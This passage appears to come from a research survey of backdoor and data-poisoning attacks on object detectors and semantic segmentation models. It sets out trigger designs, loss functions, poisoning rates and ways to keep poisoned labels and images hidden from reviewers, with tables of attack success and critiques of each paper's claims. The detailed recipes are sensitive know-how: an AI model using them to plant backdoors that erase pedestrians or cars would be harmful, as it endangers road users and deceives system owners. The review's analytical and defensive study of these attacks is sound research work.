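Luo and colleagues attacked three detectors: Faster R-CNN, Sparse R-CNN (which starts from a small set of learned boxes instead of proposing thousands of regions) and TOOD (a one-stage detector). For each, they also trained a clean model on unaltered data, then tested both models on ordinary COCO images and on copies with the trigger on every object. The table gives the mAP on both sets, and the average precision (AP) on triggered images for small, medium and large objects.

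| Detector | Training data | mAP, ordinary images | mAP, triggered images | AP small | AP medium | AP large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Clean | 37.4 | 35.2 | 19.7 | 37.7 | 46.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Poisoned | 36.9 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 15.2 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Clean | 40.0 | 35.7 | 18.7 | 36.6 | 51.4 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Poisoned | 39.0 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| TOOD | Clean | 41.7 | 39.2 | 22.0 | 40.9 | 53.1 |
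| TOOD | Poisoned | 41.1 | 13.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 19.8 |

The clean models serve as a baseline, because a patch in the middle of an object hides part of it and could lower any detector's score. On Faster R-CNN, the trigger lowered the clean model's score by 2.2 points and the poisoned model's by 26.3, so the backdoor accounts for about 24 points of the drop. The same calculation gives 27 points for Sparse R-CNN and 25 for TOOD. The patch alone affected Sparse R-CNN the most, lowering its clean model's score by 4.3 points.

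The attack worked least well on small objects. Compared with the clean model on the same triggered images, average precision fell by 57% to 61% for small objects, 77% to 84% for medium ones and 63% to 81% for large ones. Luo and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, so its trigger covers at most about ten pixels, and part of the trigger may be lost when the detector shrinks the image into a grid of features. That would not explain why the attack worked less well on large objects than on medium ones.

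These figures are strong evidence that the trigger disrupts the detectors, but weaker evidence that objects disappear. Misplaced or duplicate boxes also lower mAP, and when Dunnett and colleagues counted objects individually in 2026, fewer than half of those with triggers disappeared on Faster R-CNN. The test also put a trigger on every object, so it doesn't measure how well the detector finds an unmarked car next to a marked one, which an attacker trying to hide one pedestrian in a busy street would need to know.

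Luo and colleagues varied the trigger and the poisoning rate on Faster R-CNN. With four different trigger patterns, the poisoned models scored between 8.8 and 10.6 mAP on triggered images, while the clean model scored between 34.7 and 35.2. Performance on images without the trigger hardly changed, at 36.8 or 36.9 mAP. They conclude that an attacker can use any pattern. Four patterns on one detector are too few to establish this, but the white patch was the least effective of the four, so it had no special advantage.

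A higher poisoning rate lowered mAP on triggered images further, but also reduced it on ordinary ones. An attacker therefore has to choose between a stronger attack and a less noticeable one. (Dunnett and colleagues refer to 25% as the original poisoning rate, although Luo and colleagues' main experiments used 5%.)

The paper also includes a short demonstration with printed patches, and reports that the backdoor survived fine-tuning and pruning, two standard defences.

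### Would anybody notice the missing boxes?

On ordinary images, the poisoned detectors scored only 0.5 to 1.0 points below the clean ones. A customer could easily mistake that gap for normal variation between training runs, so these scores alone might not reveal the backdoor.

The argument that the missing boxes look like ordinary annotation errors is less convincing outside crowded pictures. Luo and colleagues' attacker picks objects at random, so some will be large and obvious. An inspector might ignore one unmarked person in a crowd, but not an unmarked bus that fills half the picture. The attacker could avoid this by choosing only crowded images, but the paper does not test whether the attack would then work as well.

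Each object without a visible box also has a white rectangle at its centre, which would not be true of real mistakes. Somebody checking a single image could easily miss the rectangle, but it would be hard to overlook in twenty examples side by side.

Finally, the annotation rule as written leaves evidence in the file. A person looking at the boxes drawn on an image would see nothing around a marked object, but a simple program could search the annotations for widths of zero and list every object the attacker had altered. Deleting the annotations, as the paper's introduction describes, would make the attack harder to find than following its formula.

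### Detector Collapse

In Luo and colleagues' attack, each trigger is meant to hide the object that carries it. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor in which one trigger anywhere in the picture disrupts detection across the whole scene. The Sponge version floods the output with false boxes, while the Blinding version makes the detector treat everything as background.

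This is a training-control attack, which requires far more access than Luo and colleagues' attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker adds triggers to 10% of the data but changes no labels. The attacker also writes the loss function, so they can teach the detector the wrong behaviour without wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues define success by two conditions on the detector $F_\theta$ and its ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$:

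$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(F_\theta(G_x(x)), y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x), y) + \alpha, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x), y) \le \beta$$

The trigger must raise the average loss by at least $\alpha$, while the loss on clean images stays below $\beta$. Any kind of error will do, so this attack is untargeted in the sense that researchers normally use for classifiers. To achieve both aims, the attacker trains one network on two tasks:

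$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ \alpha_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{poi}}(F_\theta(G_x(x)), y) + \alpha_2 \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x), y) \Big]$$

The first term is a new loss for triggered images, which differs between Sponge and Blinding, and the second is the normal training loss. The two tasks conflict, and fixed weights could let one dominate. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an existing algorithm that sets the weights using the gradient of each loss (the direction in which it increases fastest). The weights add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. For example, if the two gradients are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, the longer one gets a weight of 0.1 and the shorter one 0.9.

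**Sponge** changes three parts of the detector's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{poi}}^{\mathrm{Sponge}} = -0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{obj}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{box}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{obj}}$ adds up the probability, over all regions of the image, that the region contains an object. The minus sign makes training raise this total, so the detector starts to find objects in empty background.
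- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is supposed to make the detector more confident in the class of each false box, so that the box survives the filter for weak detections. As printed, the formula does the opposite. It averages $-\log(1 - b_c)$, where $b_c$ is the class probability, and minimising that lowers the probability. This is probably a misprint.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{box}}$ averages the square of each box's share of the image area. Minimising it shrinks the boxes. Small boxes overlap less, so non-maximum suppression deletes fewer of them as duplicates.

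The extra boxes also slow the detector down, because non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs. Ten times as many boxes require roughly a hundred times as many comparisons at worst. The worst-case running time is therefore quadratic, although Zhang and colleagues call it factorial.

**Blinding** reverses the objectness term, so that training lowers the probability of an object in every region. It also maximises the entropy of the class prediction for each object:

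$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{poi}}^{\mathrm{Blinding}} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{obj}} - \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H(P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the list of class probabilities for object $i$. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. With COCO's 80 classes, each would then have a probability of 1.25%, far too low to pass an ordinary confidence threshold.

### How much of the scene collapses?

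Zhang and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5-s, a small one-stage detector. Each triggered image had one chessboard patch in a random place, covering 1/64 of the image and blended half and half with the pixels underneath. The table gives mAP on ordinary images, then on triggered ones.

| Dataset and detector | Clean model | Luo and colleagues' attack | Sponge | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
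| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 37.4 / 33.2 | 35.5 / 16.6 | 35.8 / 0.4 | 36.0 / 6.6 |
| COCO, YOLOv5-s | 35.3 / 32.6 | 33.9 / 22.6 | 34.5 / 2.1 | 34.1 / 8.5 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 49.8 / 46.6 | 47.0 / 17.4 | 47.9 / 0.6 | 48.2 / 11.1 |
| VOC, YOLOv5-s | 52.7 / 50.3 | 48.7 / 33.0 | 50.4 / 3.6 | 50.1 / 13.5 |

When triggered, Sponge almost eliminated the detectors' performance. On ordinary images, the backdoored detectors' mAP was at most 2.3 points below the clean model's. The introduction's claim that Faster R-CNN deteriorated by about 99.9% on VOC is slightly too high, since a fall from 47.9 to 0.6 is 98.7%.

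Blinding was less complete. On VOC, YOLOv5-s with the Blinding backdoor still had an mAP of 28.4 on triggered images at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 77.2 for the clean model, so it must still have detected a fair number of objects. Zhang and colleagues infer from the low mAP that the detector missed most objects, but like Luo and colleagues, they did not count the misses.

The comparison with Luo and colleagues' attack is unfair because their method puts a patch in the centre of every object it is meant to hide, whereas this test used one patch in a random place. Even under these conditions, the older attack cut mAP on Faster R-CNN by more than half, which is surprising. The version that Zhang and colleagues trained may have differed from the original in ways they do not describe.

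Sponge also made detection much slower. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, YOLOv5-s took 5.1 milliseconds to process a COCO image without the attack and 114.3 milliseconds with it. That is fewer than nine frames a second, too slow for video at 30 frames a second. Faster R-CNN went from 77 to 754 milliseconds on the same card. Zhang and colleagues report a slowdown of seven to ten times, but they average the times from an ordinary processor and two graphics cards, so the slower processor has the most influence on the result. On the graphics cards alone, YOLOv5-s became about 22 times slower on COCO.

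When Zhang and colleagues varied the settings on YOLOv5-s, the poisoning rate made little difference, and four trigger patterns gave similar results. Larger triggers worked better. Of Sponge's three terms, the objectness term mattered most. Removing either of the other two also weakened the attack. mAP on triggered images was about 9 points higher without the box term and 12 points higher without the class term.

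### A basketball as the trigger

To work, a fixed pattern has to look much the same at test time as it did in training, but a printed picture looks distorted when the camera moves to one side. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by teaching the detector to respond to basketballs in general instead of a particular image. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add basketballs of slightly different appearance to clean training pictures, so they didn't need to photograph hundreds of them. At test time, they put a real basketball in front of the camera.

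They tested the YOLOv5-s detector trained on COCO at five viewing angles between 15° and 165° and at five distances between 1 and 5 metres, taking 100 consecutive frames at each position. The real basketball triggered the backdoor in an average of 76.3% of frames across the angles and 75.0% across the distances. The chessboard, the best of the fixed patterns across the angles, averaged 51.6% and 34.7%. All the triggers worked in at least 88% of frames when seen straight on. At the most extreme angles, the basketball still worked in about 60% of frames, while each fixed pattern worked in less than 17%. At the greatest distance, the basketball worked in 40.5% of frames and the fixed patterns never worked.

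Zhang and colleagues do not define exactly what counted as a successful frame. The 100 frames at each position are consecutive and nearly identical, so they are worth far fewer than 100 independent tests. Still, the advantage at long range and wide angles is too large to dismiss. The drawback for the attacker is that an ordinary object can set off the backdoor by accident, and an owner who sees the detector fail near a basketball may work out why. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a rare object instead.

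Detector Collapse has large effects, which makes their cause harder to hide. Sponge covers the picture with false boxes and slows the system down. Blinding is less conspicuous because an empty result is normal for an empty road. An attack that hides one marked pedestrian and leaves the rest of the scene correct would be harder to notice than either, if it works as intended.

### Why a classifier cannot report nothing

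The untargeted watermark by Li, Bai and colleagues is the closest equivalent among attacks on classifiers, and its correct-label version maximises the same average entropy as Blinding. The result is different because detectors discard low-confidence boxes. If a ten-class classifier gives nine classes a probability just under 10% and the tenth slightly more, it still outputs the tenth, but a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would discard a box with those scores. Uncertainty alone can therefore hide an object from a detector, while it only makes a classifier's label arbitrary.

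An arbitrary label can also be correct. In Li, Bai and colleagues' ImageNet test of the random-label version, 17.4% of the images the model classified correctly without the trigger kept their correct label with it. The errors were not fully random either, with an unpredictability score of 2.72, compared with 3.91 for fifty equally likely answers.

Sponge has no counterpart in an ordinary classifier, which does the same amount of computation for every image and has no list of boxes to fill and no duplicate filter to overload.

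## How does the hidden attack on segmentation work, and what followed it?

Like a classifier, a segmentation model cannot report nothing, because it has no confidence threshold below which a pixel stays blank. Some datasets include a class named "background", but the model has to learn and predict that class like any other. (Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever object a user points to, can return an empty mask because it does not assign classes.)

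An attacker who wants to erase a pedestrian must therefore choose a replacement class. Pixels relabeled as road may blend into the road around them, but relabeling them as sky leaves a pedestrian-shaped patch of sky in the middle of the street. Li and colleagues introduced a compact way to specify a replacement for every class in *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*.

### One fixed map or one changed class

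Li and colleagues tried two kinds of poison-only attack. In the image-level attack, the attacker replaces the whole label map of every triggered training image with the map of one road scene, picked at random from the dataset. A bedroom and a beach with the trigger would both get that road scene's labels.

In the fine-grained attack, the new map depends on the old one. The attacker fills in an attack matrix $A$, which has a row and a column for each of the $K$ classes. A 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ means that pixels of class $i$ become class $j$. Each row contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every class has exactly one replacement, which can be the class itself. If $y_{m,n}$ is the true class of pixel $(m,n)$, its new label is

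$$\hat{y}_{m,n} = \arg\max_{k} \; A_{y_{m,n},\,k}$$

Take an image of nine pixels with three classes: sky (1), person (2) and palm (3). To turn people into palms, the attacker uses this matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&3\\1&2&3\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{y} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&3\\1&3&3\\1&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of $A$ applies to the two person pixels. Its 1 is in the third column, so their new label is palm. The sky and palm pixels keep their labels because the first and third rows map those classes to themselves.

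The matrix depends only on a pixel's class, not its position, so it cannot produce the road scene of the image-level attack, which might need one sky pixel to become road and another to become building. It also cannot turn one person into a palm while leaving the person beside them unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested two matrices, one that relabels people as palms and one that relabels every class as wall. They count both as fine-grained, but the second makes the model label every pixel of a triggered image as wall, so in practice it is another image-level attack.

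### The results of 2021

The experiments used three networks that were strong at the time, DeepLabv3, DenseASPP and DANet, trained on ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes. The trigger was either the black line or an ordinary object already in the picture. The table gives the share of pixels that received the attacker's label.

| Attack | Trigger | DeepLabv3 | DenseASPP | DANet | Unpoisoned models |
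|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map becomes one road scene | Black line | 96.9% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 8.9–9.1% |
| Whole map becomes one road scene | Grass | 63.3% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 13.0–13.5% |
| Every class becomes wall | Black line | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 14.8–16.8% |
| Every class becomes wall | Wall | 62.9% | 50.9% | 71.6% | 14.8–16.8% |
| Person becomes palm | Black line | 77.9% | 83.2% | 81.9% | 0% |
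| Person becomes palm | Wall | 71.9% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 0% |

The attackers poisoned 10% of the images to make the model label everything as wall, and nearly 20% to make it label people as palms. For the road-scene attack, Li and colleagues give only the rate for the version with grass, which was nearly 10%.

An unpoisoned model can score above zero because success means matching the attacker's labels, some of which happen to be correct. If the attacker's road scene has sky along the top, an unpoisoned model matches it there when it correctly labels the sky in a beach photograph. When the target is wall, every real wall the model recognises counts as a success. In the palm test, an unpoisoned model would have had to mistake people for palm trees to score, and none did. The road-scene attack with the black line scored 88 to 90 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned model.

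Turning people into palms is also harder than producing the road scene, which only requires the network to detect the trigger and output a memorised map. To change only the people, the network has to find them first, and some of the failures are probably people it would have missed anyway. The rest of the scene stayed about as accurate as usual. With the black line present, the three models' outputs matched the attacker's map on 74.2% to 76.8% of all pixels, compared with 73.6% to 76.1% for the true map on ordinary images.

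Ordinary objects worked less well as triggers, especially in the attacks that replaced the whole map. Li and colleagues explain that such objects are harder for networks to memorise than a black line. Ordinary objects can also expose the attack in normal use. To make a model label people as palms, Li and colleagues relabelled every training image that contained both a person and a wall, so the model would make this mistake whenever somebody stood near a wall.

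In 2026, Zhang and colleagues re-ran the black-line attack on road scenes for *Poisoning the Pixels*, and it changed only 18% of the intended pixels. Later attackers still tried to change one class but looked for better triggers.

### A trigger away from the victim

Li and colleagues' black line runs along the top of the image, so the attacker needs access to the image file. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) wanted a trigger that somebody could print and leave in a street. It had to work anywhere except on the victim, because an attacker who puts up a roadside poster cannot control where the cars will be.

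A distant trigger can work because segmentation networks use a wide area around each pixel to decide, for example, whether a grey pixel belongs to a road or a building. DeepLabV3 does this using filters with gaps between the points they sample. A 3 × 3 filter without gaps is 3 points wide, but with two unused points between each pair, the same nine points cover a width of 7. The network combines filters with several spacings, so a pattern some distance from a car can influence the car's label.

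In the basic version, the attacker places a picture of Hello Kitty at random within a single object or surface outside the victim class, then relabels every victim-class pixel in that image. In Li and colleagues' terms, this is an ordinary attack matrix that changes a single class. On Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, cars became road, and the trigger measured 55 × 55 pixels in a 512 × 1,024 image, or about 0.6% of its area. On PASCAL VOC, people became background, with a trigger of 15 × 15 pixels.

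Lan and colleagues found that the attack weakened as the trigger moved further from the victim. They proposed two changes to the poisoned data. **Nearest neighbour injection** puts the trigger close to the victim in the training images, so the network can learn the connection more easily. If $V$ is the set of victim pixels, the distance from a possible trigger centre $c$ is

$$d(c) = \min_{p \in V} \lVert c - p \rVert_2$$

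The algorithm picks the closest position outside the victim whose distance from it lies between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is useful because a trigger centred right at the edge of a car would have half of its area on the car.

**Pixel random labelling** is for attackers who can't count on placing the trigger close to the cars. After relabelling the cars, the attacker chooses some other pixels at random and gives each one a class drawn from those present in the same image, so a few tree pixels might become road or sidewalk. The network can't predict these labels from the surrounding pixels, but it can lower its loss a little by learning which classes the whole image contains, which requires information from far away. Lan and colleagues argue that a network that uses such information also responds more strongly to a distant trigger.

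Other researchers' tests support the second idea. In *RePAIR*, Brosch and Maag (2026) re-ran the published attacks to test a defence. On DeepLabV3+, a later version of DeepLabV3, the attack with nearest neighbour injection made the model label 88.6% of car pixels as road, and the one with random labelling raised this to 97.4%. Brosch and Maag relabelled 50,000 extra pixels in each poisoned image, which is a lot of wrong labels for an inspector to overlook.

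### Choosing the victim by placing the trigger

Unlike the Influencer attack, which fixes the victim class before training, Mao and colleagues' object-free attack, also from 2023, lets the attacker choose the victim later. "Object-free" means the attack is not tied to one class of object. As Brosch and Maag describe it, the attacker places a faint chessboard inside an object in a training image and relabels that object as the target class. In their version, the chessboard measures 29 × 29 pixels and has a strength of 40%. The marked object and the chessboard's position vary from image to image, while the target class stays the same.

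The network can then learn to label anything carrying the chessboard as road. At test time, the attacker puts the pattern on a car or a person to erase that object. Luo and colleagues' attack on detectors works on any class in the same way. An attack matrix cannot describe the object-free attack, because a pixel's new label depends on the trigger's location as well as the pixel's class.

The attack scored lower than Influencer in two re-tests on street scenes. Zhang and colleagues measured 78.6%, compared with 83.1% for Influencer, and Brosch and Maag measured 60.8%. Brosch and Maag's score may be unfair to it. They count all the car pixels in a triggered image, so if the chessboard marks one of several cars, the others lower the score even when the attack works as designed. On PASCAL VOC, where pictures often contain only one main object, they list a success rate of 99.7% for the object-free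 attack and 16.1% for ConSeg, the attack described next. (Their text gives the 99.7% to ConSeg, so they may have swapped the two figures.)

### A natural trigger with help from the labels

Ordinary objects had been weak triggers in 2021. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen them by changing the labels. They argue that earlier attacks contradicted what a network learns about context. For example, road usually appears next to sidewalks and cars, so a rider-shaped area labeled "road" in an unusual place is hard to learn.

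The attacker cuts an object such as a motorcycle out of one training image and pastes it, along with its label, into another that contains the victim class, so the pasted object is still correctly labeled. The attacker then relabels the victim, for example from rider to road. Finally, the attacker counts which classes most often share an image with the target class. For road in Cityscapes, these are background, sidewalk, car, person and terrain. The attacker assigns each of these five classes to four random pixels inside the rider, 20 pixels in all.

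Abbasi and colleagues tested ConSeg on six networks with each of three datasets, poisoning 10% of the training images. The attack made the networks label riders as road on Cityscapes, people as sidewalk on BDD100K (a set of American driving scenes) and people as cats on PASCAL VOC. Its success rates ranged from 94.5% to 99.99%. Their version of Li and colleagues' attack, with a building as the trigger, averaged 83.5%. That is 14.3 points below ConSeg's average, a slightly smaller gap than the 15.55% they report. ConSeg also beat their version of Influencer by an average of 3.7 points, mostly because of its lead on BDD100K, though Influencer was marginally ahead on Cityscapes.

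The few extra pixels seem to have strengthened the attack. In follow-up tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the success rate rose by 8.75% when the attacker used five classes, and it rose further with more pixels per class. They attribute this to the pixels recreating the target's usual surroundings, although the changed pixels lie inside the victim, not around it. Lan and colleagues had already shown that randomly relabelled pixels could strengthen an attack, so scattered wrong labels might help even if the classes were unrelated to the target. Abbasi and colleagues did not compare their five classes with five unrelated ones, a test that would have distinguished between the two explanations.

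It is also uncertain how much the attack depends on the motorcycle. Replacing it at test time with six other motorcycles, three of them from BDD100K, kept the success rate between 94.1% and 94.5%. The paper concludes that the backdoor responds to motorcycles in general. But the rate would be just as steady if the model often labelled riders as road without any trigger. Mean IoU on ordinary images would barely reveal this, since riders are one of 19 classes, and the main comparison includes no unpoisoned model. A test on riders with no motorcycle nearby would settle the question.

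### The attack types of BADSEG

All of these attacks are meant to make the model label an object as something else, usually background. Zhang and colleagues built a method called BADSEG to test a wider range of errors. They sort the errors by whether the victim and the target are each countable objects or uncountable regions such as road and sky, which they call "background".

| Attack | Example | Closest attack on a detector |
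|---|---|---|
| Object to object | Car becomes person | Misclassification |
| Object to background | Car becomes road | Disappearance |
| Background to object | Road becomes car | Generation |
| Background to background | Sidewalk becomes road | None |

The last attack has no equivalent for object detectors, because they don't label sidewalks or roads. A car that relies on a segmentation model to find the drivable area could steer onto a sidewalk even if it detected every object.

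Two further variants limit when the error occurs. In an **instance-level attack**, only the car with the trigger should change label. A **conditional attack** requires both the trigger and another property, such as the car being red, so the trigger should have no effect on a blue car. Zhang and colleagues call these two variants fine-grained and the four attacks in the table coarse-grained. Under Li and colleagues' definition, however, an attack was already fine-grained if it changed one class and left the others correct.

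BADSEG is poison-only, but the attacker prepares the trigger with a substitute model. For attacks on objects, the search covers four shapes, six sizes, three kinds of position, one to five copies and seven strengths, which makes 2,520 combinations. Training a model for each would take too long. Instead, the attacker gives every option a probability and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. Gradients need choices that can change smoothly, so the method replaces a hard choice between options with a weighted mixture:

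$$\eta_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log \xi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j + \log \xi_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the current probability of option $i$, $g_i$ is random noise that makes the search try different options, and $\eta_i$ is the option's weight in the mixture. As the attacker lowers the temperature $\tau$, one option gets almost all the weight. When the search ends, the attacker uses the most probable option for each property.

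The attacker also uses the substitute to choose which class should become which, by averaging the network's internal features over all the pixels of each class and measuring the distance between the averages. Zhang and colleagues expected classes that are close together, such as car and road, to be easier to swap. Although building and vegetation were the closest pair, they turned sidewalk into road, a swap that ranked seventeenth but would be far more dangerous in traffic.

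### How well BADSEG works

The main tests used BDD100K and three networks, the fairly modern ConvNeXt-T and the older PSPNet and DeepLabV3. Each cell shows the share of victim pixels that received the target label, then mIoU on ordinary images.

| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car becomes person | 93.5% / 62.7 | 90.9% / 50.5 | 93.7% / 57.4 |
| Car becomes road | 94.3% / 63.1 | 93.3% / 57.8 | 91.0% / 57.9 |
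| Road becomes car | 98.4% / 62.6 | 97.8% / 49.8 | 95.9% / 58.7 |
| Sidewalk becomes road | 93.2% / 62.8 | 93.2% / 49.1 | 90.5% / 57.4 |
| No attack | – / 63.2 | – / 58.9 | – / 60.6 |

The attack that adds a false car worked best on all three networks, just as generation was the easiest of BadDet's attacks on detectors. Zhang and colleagues measure its success only on the pixels where the false car should appear. The ConvNeXt-T figures match those they list for poisoning 20% of the images. With 5% poisoned, the four attacks still succeeded on 87.9% to 93.5% of pixels.

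The paper's claim that the attacks largely preserve normal performance holds for ConvNeXt-T, which lost at most 0.6 points, but not for PSPNet, which lost between 8 and 10 points in three of the four attacks. A customer who knew PSPNet's normal score on this dataset would have good reason to suspect a fault.

The instance-level attack made the model label 90.8% of a single marked car's pixels as road. Performance on the rest of the triggered image stayed close to normal, which suggests that most other cars kept their labels, but Zhang and colleagues give no separate score for unmarked cars. The conditional attack made the model label 89.7% to 92.0% of the pixels of red cars with the trigger as road, depending on how many poisoned examples met the condition. Zhang and colleagues show a picture in which only the red car changes, but they do not report how often the trigger also worked on cars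 of other colours, so it is hard to know whether the model learned the condition or just the trigger.

The next table compares the newer attacks from three papers. Abbasi and colleagues made models label riders as road, and the other two teams made them label cars as road.

| Attack | Abbasi and colleagues: Cityscapes, six networks | Zhang and colleagues: BDD100K, ConvNeXt-T | Brosch and Maag: Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ |
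|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer | 93.8–100% | 83.1% | 88.6% (near trigger), 97.4% (random labels) |
| Object-free | – | 78.6% | 60.8% |
| ConSeg | 94.5–99.8% | – | 86.2% |
| BADSEG | – | 94.3% | 95.5% |

Brosch and Maag's results deserve the most weight because they had no attack of their own to promote. In their tests, Influencer with random labelling did slightly better than BADSEG. Their backdoored models also lost more performance on clean images than the original papers suggest. Across eight attacks, DeepLabV3+ averaged 73.3 mIoU, compared with 78.7 without an attack, and the worst model scored about 63.

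On ADE20K, the dataset Li and colleagues had used, every attack Brosch and Maag tried made the model label less than 5% of car pixels as road. Brosch and Maag do not establish why. Their results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, who had poisoned about twice as many images for their palm attack and used people as the victim class. But they show that an attack that works on street scenes may fail on a more varied dataset.

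### Why cars vanish and trains do not

The attack's success depends heavily on the victim class. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make ConvNeXt-T label different objects as road, they succeeded on 94.3% of pixels for cars, 79.7% for bicycles, 75.0% for people, about 40% for riders and motorcycles, and only 1.4% for trains.

They attribute the failure on trains to how few there are in the dataset. A poisoned image can teach the network to erase a train only if it contains one, and driving scenes rarely do. A related test supports this explanation. When cars were the victims and train was the target class, the attack succeeded on 92.8% of pixels. The network could output "train" when the trigger told it to, because it had seen plenty of triggered cars. It had too few triggered trains to learn the reverse. (If the test images also contain few trains, the 1.4% itself is a rough estimate.)

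Zhang and colleagues also argue that attacks work better when the victim class resembles the target class, and found that success rose with similarity across the eight victim classes. But those classes also differ in how common they are. When cars were the only victim, similarity made little difference, with success rates between 90.6% and 94.3% for all eleven background targets. Even sky reached 92.5%. An attacker who wants to erase cars can apparently replace them with almost any background class.

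The trigger's position also matters. With the trigger at the centre of a car, 94.3% of the car's pixels became road, compared with 88.9% when it was at a random place on the car and 70.1% when it was outside the car. This fits Lan and colleagues' finding about distance, since a trigger beside the car can affect the car's pixels only through context. The same effect appears on a larger scale with sidewalks. One small trigger turned 48.6% of sidewalk pixels into road, and five turned 93.2%, probably because a sidewalk can stretch across the whole picture, leaving most of it far from any single trigger. Position mattered much less for turning cars into people, which had 90.2% success even when the trigger was outside the car. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why.

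By comparison, the trigger's shape hardly mattered. A circle, a square, a triangle and a Batman logo gave results within three points of one another in every attack. In the attack that makes the model label cars as road, the logo did slightly better than the circle chosen by Zhang and colleagues' search, and a larger circle did better still, although they say the chosen settings consistently performed best.

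Trigger position also complicates their claim that BADSEG outperforms Influencer. BADSEG reached 94.3% with its trigger at the centre of the car, a position Influencer does not allow. With the trigger outside the car, BADSEG reached only 70.1%, below Influencer's 83.1%. The two triggers also differ in size and strength, so this is not a controlled comparison, but much of BADSEG's advantage may come from putting the trigger on the victim.

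## How far can poisoned images and labels be concealed?

All the poison-only attacks on detectors and segmentation models described so far change annotations as well as images, so a careful reviewer could spot the incorrect annotations. Some researchers have tried to remove this evidence by keeping the labels correct, and others have tried to make the trigger hard to see.

### A trigger that means "no object"

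Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, made detectors miss objects without changing any bounding boxes in the training data. Their attacker pastes copies of the trigger into empty parts of the training images, away from annotated objects. The annotations stay correct because those areas contain nothing to annotate.

The attack exploits the way detectors learn about background. A YOLO detector divides the image into a grid and gives each candidate box $j$ in cell $i$ a confidence $C_{ij}$ that it contains an object. For candidates that match no object, the target confidence is zero, and this part of the loss is

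$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{noobj}} = \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}_{ij}^{\mathrm{noobj}}\,(C_{ij} - 0)^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{ij}^{\mathrm{noobj}}$ is 1 for a candidate without an object and 0 otherwise. Training pushes these confidences down. Since the trigger appears only in the background, the network can learn it as a sign that no object is present. At test time, the attacker puts the trigger in the middle of a car or a person, and the confidence there should fall as well. Faster R-CNN learns a similar distinction when it proposes regions. The attack doesn't depend on the object's class, so it can hide anything the detector recognises.

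To generate false objects, the attacker instead puts the trigger at the centre of every object of one class. Cheng and colleagues chose hair dryers, which appear in only 0.16% of COCO's training images. The bounding boxes around the hair dryers are also correct, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with that class.

Four detectors were trained on COCO's 118,000 training images and tested on another 5,000. The trigger was a patch of random noise, and each image poisoned for the disappearance attack contained five opaque copies of it.

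| Detector | Images poisoned for disappearance | Objects that disappeared | Objects lost by an unpoisoned detector | False hair dryers per trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 94.2% |

Clean mAP fell by at most 0.9 points. The disappearance rates leave out objects less than five times as wide or tall as the trigger.

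The paper's headline result from 2023, a success rate above 92% with 5% of the images poisoned, comes from a follow-up test that seems to have used only YOLOv3, since the results at a 10% poisoning rate match that detector's. In this test, 92.6% of objects disappeared at the 5% rate, but only 43.9% at 1%.

Poisoned images can be conspicuous even when their boxes are correct. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, every training image had five squares of noise, which a reviewer would notice without checking any boxes. Even the version that poisoned only 5% of the images altered about 5,900 of them. Fewer or fainter triggers might be harder to notice and still work, since one trigger per image hid 99.3% of objects and half-transparent triggers hid 98.7%. But Cheng and colleagues tested these changes one at a time and with every training image poisoned, so it is uncertain how well a few faint triggers in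 a few images would work.

They also noticed that YOLOv3 learned to make objects disappear after one pass through the data, but took longer to learn to generate them. They suspect that a trigger is easier to associate with background textures than with a specific class. A simpler explanation is that the detector saw far fewer triggered hair dryers in each pass.

### A person who appears only after resizing

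*TransCAB* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022; also titled *MACAB*) hid the trigger from reviewers by exploiting the automatic resizing of images between inspection and training. Photographs are usually larger than a detector's input, so the training software shrinks them. The attacker creates a picture that shows one scene at full size and a different one after shrinking.

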